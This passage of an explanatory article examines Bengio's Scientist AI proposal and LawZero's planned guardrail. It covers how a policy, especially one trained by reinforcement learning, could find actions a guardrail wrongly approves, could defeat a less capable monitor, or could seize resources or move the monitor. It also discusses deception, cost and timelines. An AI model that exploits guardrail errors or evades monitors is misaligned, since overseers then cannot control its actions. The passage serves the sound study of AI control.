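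Bengio thinks the main danger is that the policy, the part that chooses actions, will find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful action in 1,000, a policy that considers only ten actions will seldom come across a mistake, but one that considers a million harmful shortcuts will find about 1,000 that the guardrail approves. It will choose one of them if shortcuts work better than legitimate methods. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to get past the guardrail would find the mistakes even faster.

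Bengio's answer is to use the same neural network as both the policy and the guardrail, answering different kinds of question. The trainers could then stop the policy from optimising hard in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The system would also reject questions and actions that the network was unsure about. He says that either version of Scientist AI would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly initialised network couldn't achieve.

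This is plausible for the guardrail half, but the published theorem doesn't carry over to the policy without further work. The theorem relies on consequence invariance, whereas a policy is useful only if it selects actions for their effects. Seizing land or moving the monitor may help with almost any goal, so a good policy would select such actions more often than chance. Bengio says the training would be modified to deal with this, but the formal argument he and his colleagues released in July excludes agents built on top of the Predictor.

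This answer gives the least protection to LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for the agents that AI companies already have. Those companies train their agents separately, often by reinforcement learning, so LawZero would control only the guardrail. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but also that an agent might defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself. Both could be true if judging harm is easier than planning it, though that seems doubtful when the plan is clever.

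### Competition, cost and the risk of arriving too late

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's worry about competition applies fully to such an agent, because a company that removed the guardrail would have a faster agent with more actions to choose from. Bengio similarly says that today's AI companies take risks they would otherwise avoid, since a company that held back a dangerous model would fall behind. He thinks a method that was both safe and capable would change this, because companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it and governments could more easily require it.

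Wiblin replied that this depends on the cost. In his summary of the episode, he says critics think Scientist AI would be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and that it might arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Using an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost of training, and Bengio agrees that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropists by the time of the interview, and the 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany is still far short of the billions needed.

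Bengio replies that the method can use the same network designs, hardware and much of the same data as existing models, so a model of a given size shouldn't cost much more to train. LawZero only has to pay for a demonstration. It plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It will also retrain larger existing models to see whether they become less deceptive without becoming less capable as training continues. The retraining results may be hard to interpret, since LawZero's researchers found that most openly available models do worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those tests.

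Bengio also expects Scientist AI to reason better than current systems, because models that learn causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that companies were preoccupied with small improvements to the current approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. That explanation was reasonable in April but has been weaker since July.

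Wiblin also described how many safety researchers justify working on existing systems instead. If patching the worst problems cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, eliminating the remaining 10 points is worth only a quarter as much. If the method for eliminating them has a one in five chance of succeeding in time, its expected benefit is 2 points, against 40 for the patches. Bengio answers that the world has the resources to do both, and that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. This seems right as an argument for funding LawZero, because its budget is tiny beside what the companies spend. It doesn't show that the method will be ready in time.

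He wants LawZero to have something useful to offer whenever time runs out, starting with a rough guardrail that slows the danger while work on the agent continues. He said the agent might take "more years than months". But if LawZero builds the guardrail by retraining an existing model, the theorem won't cover that first version.
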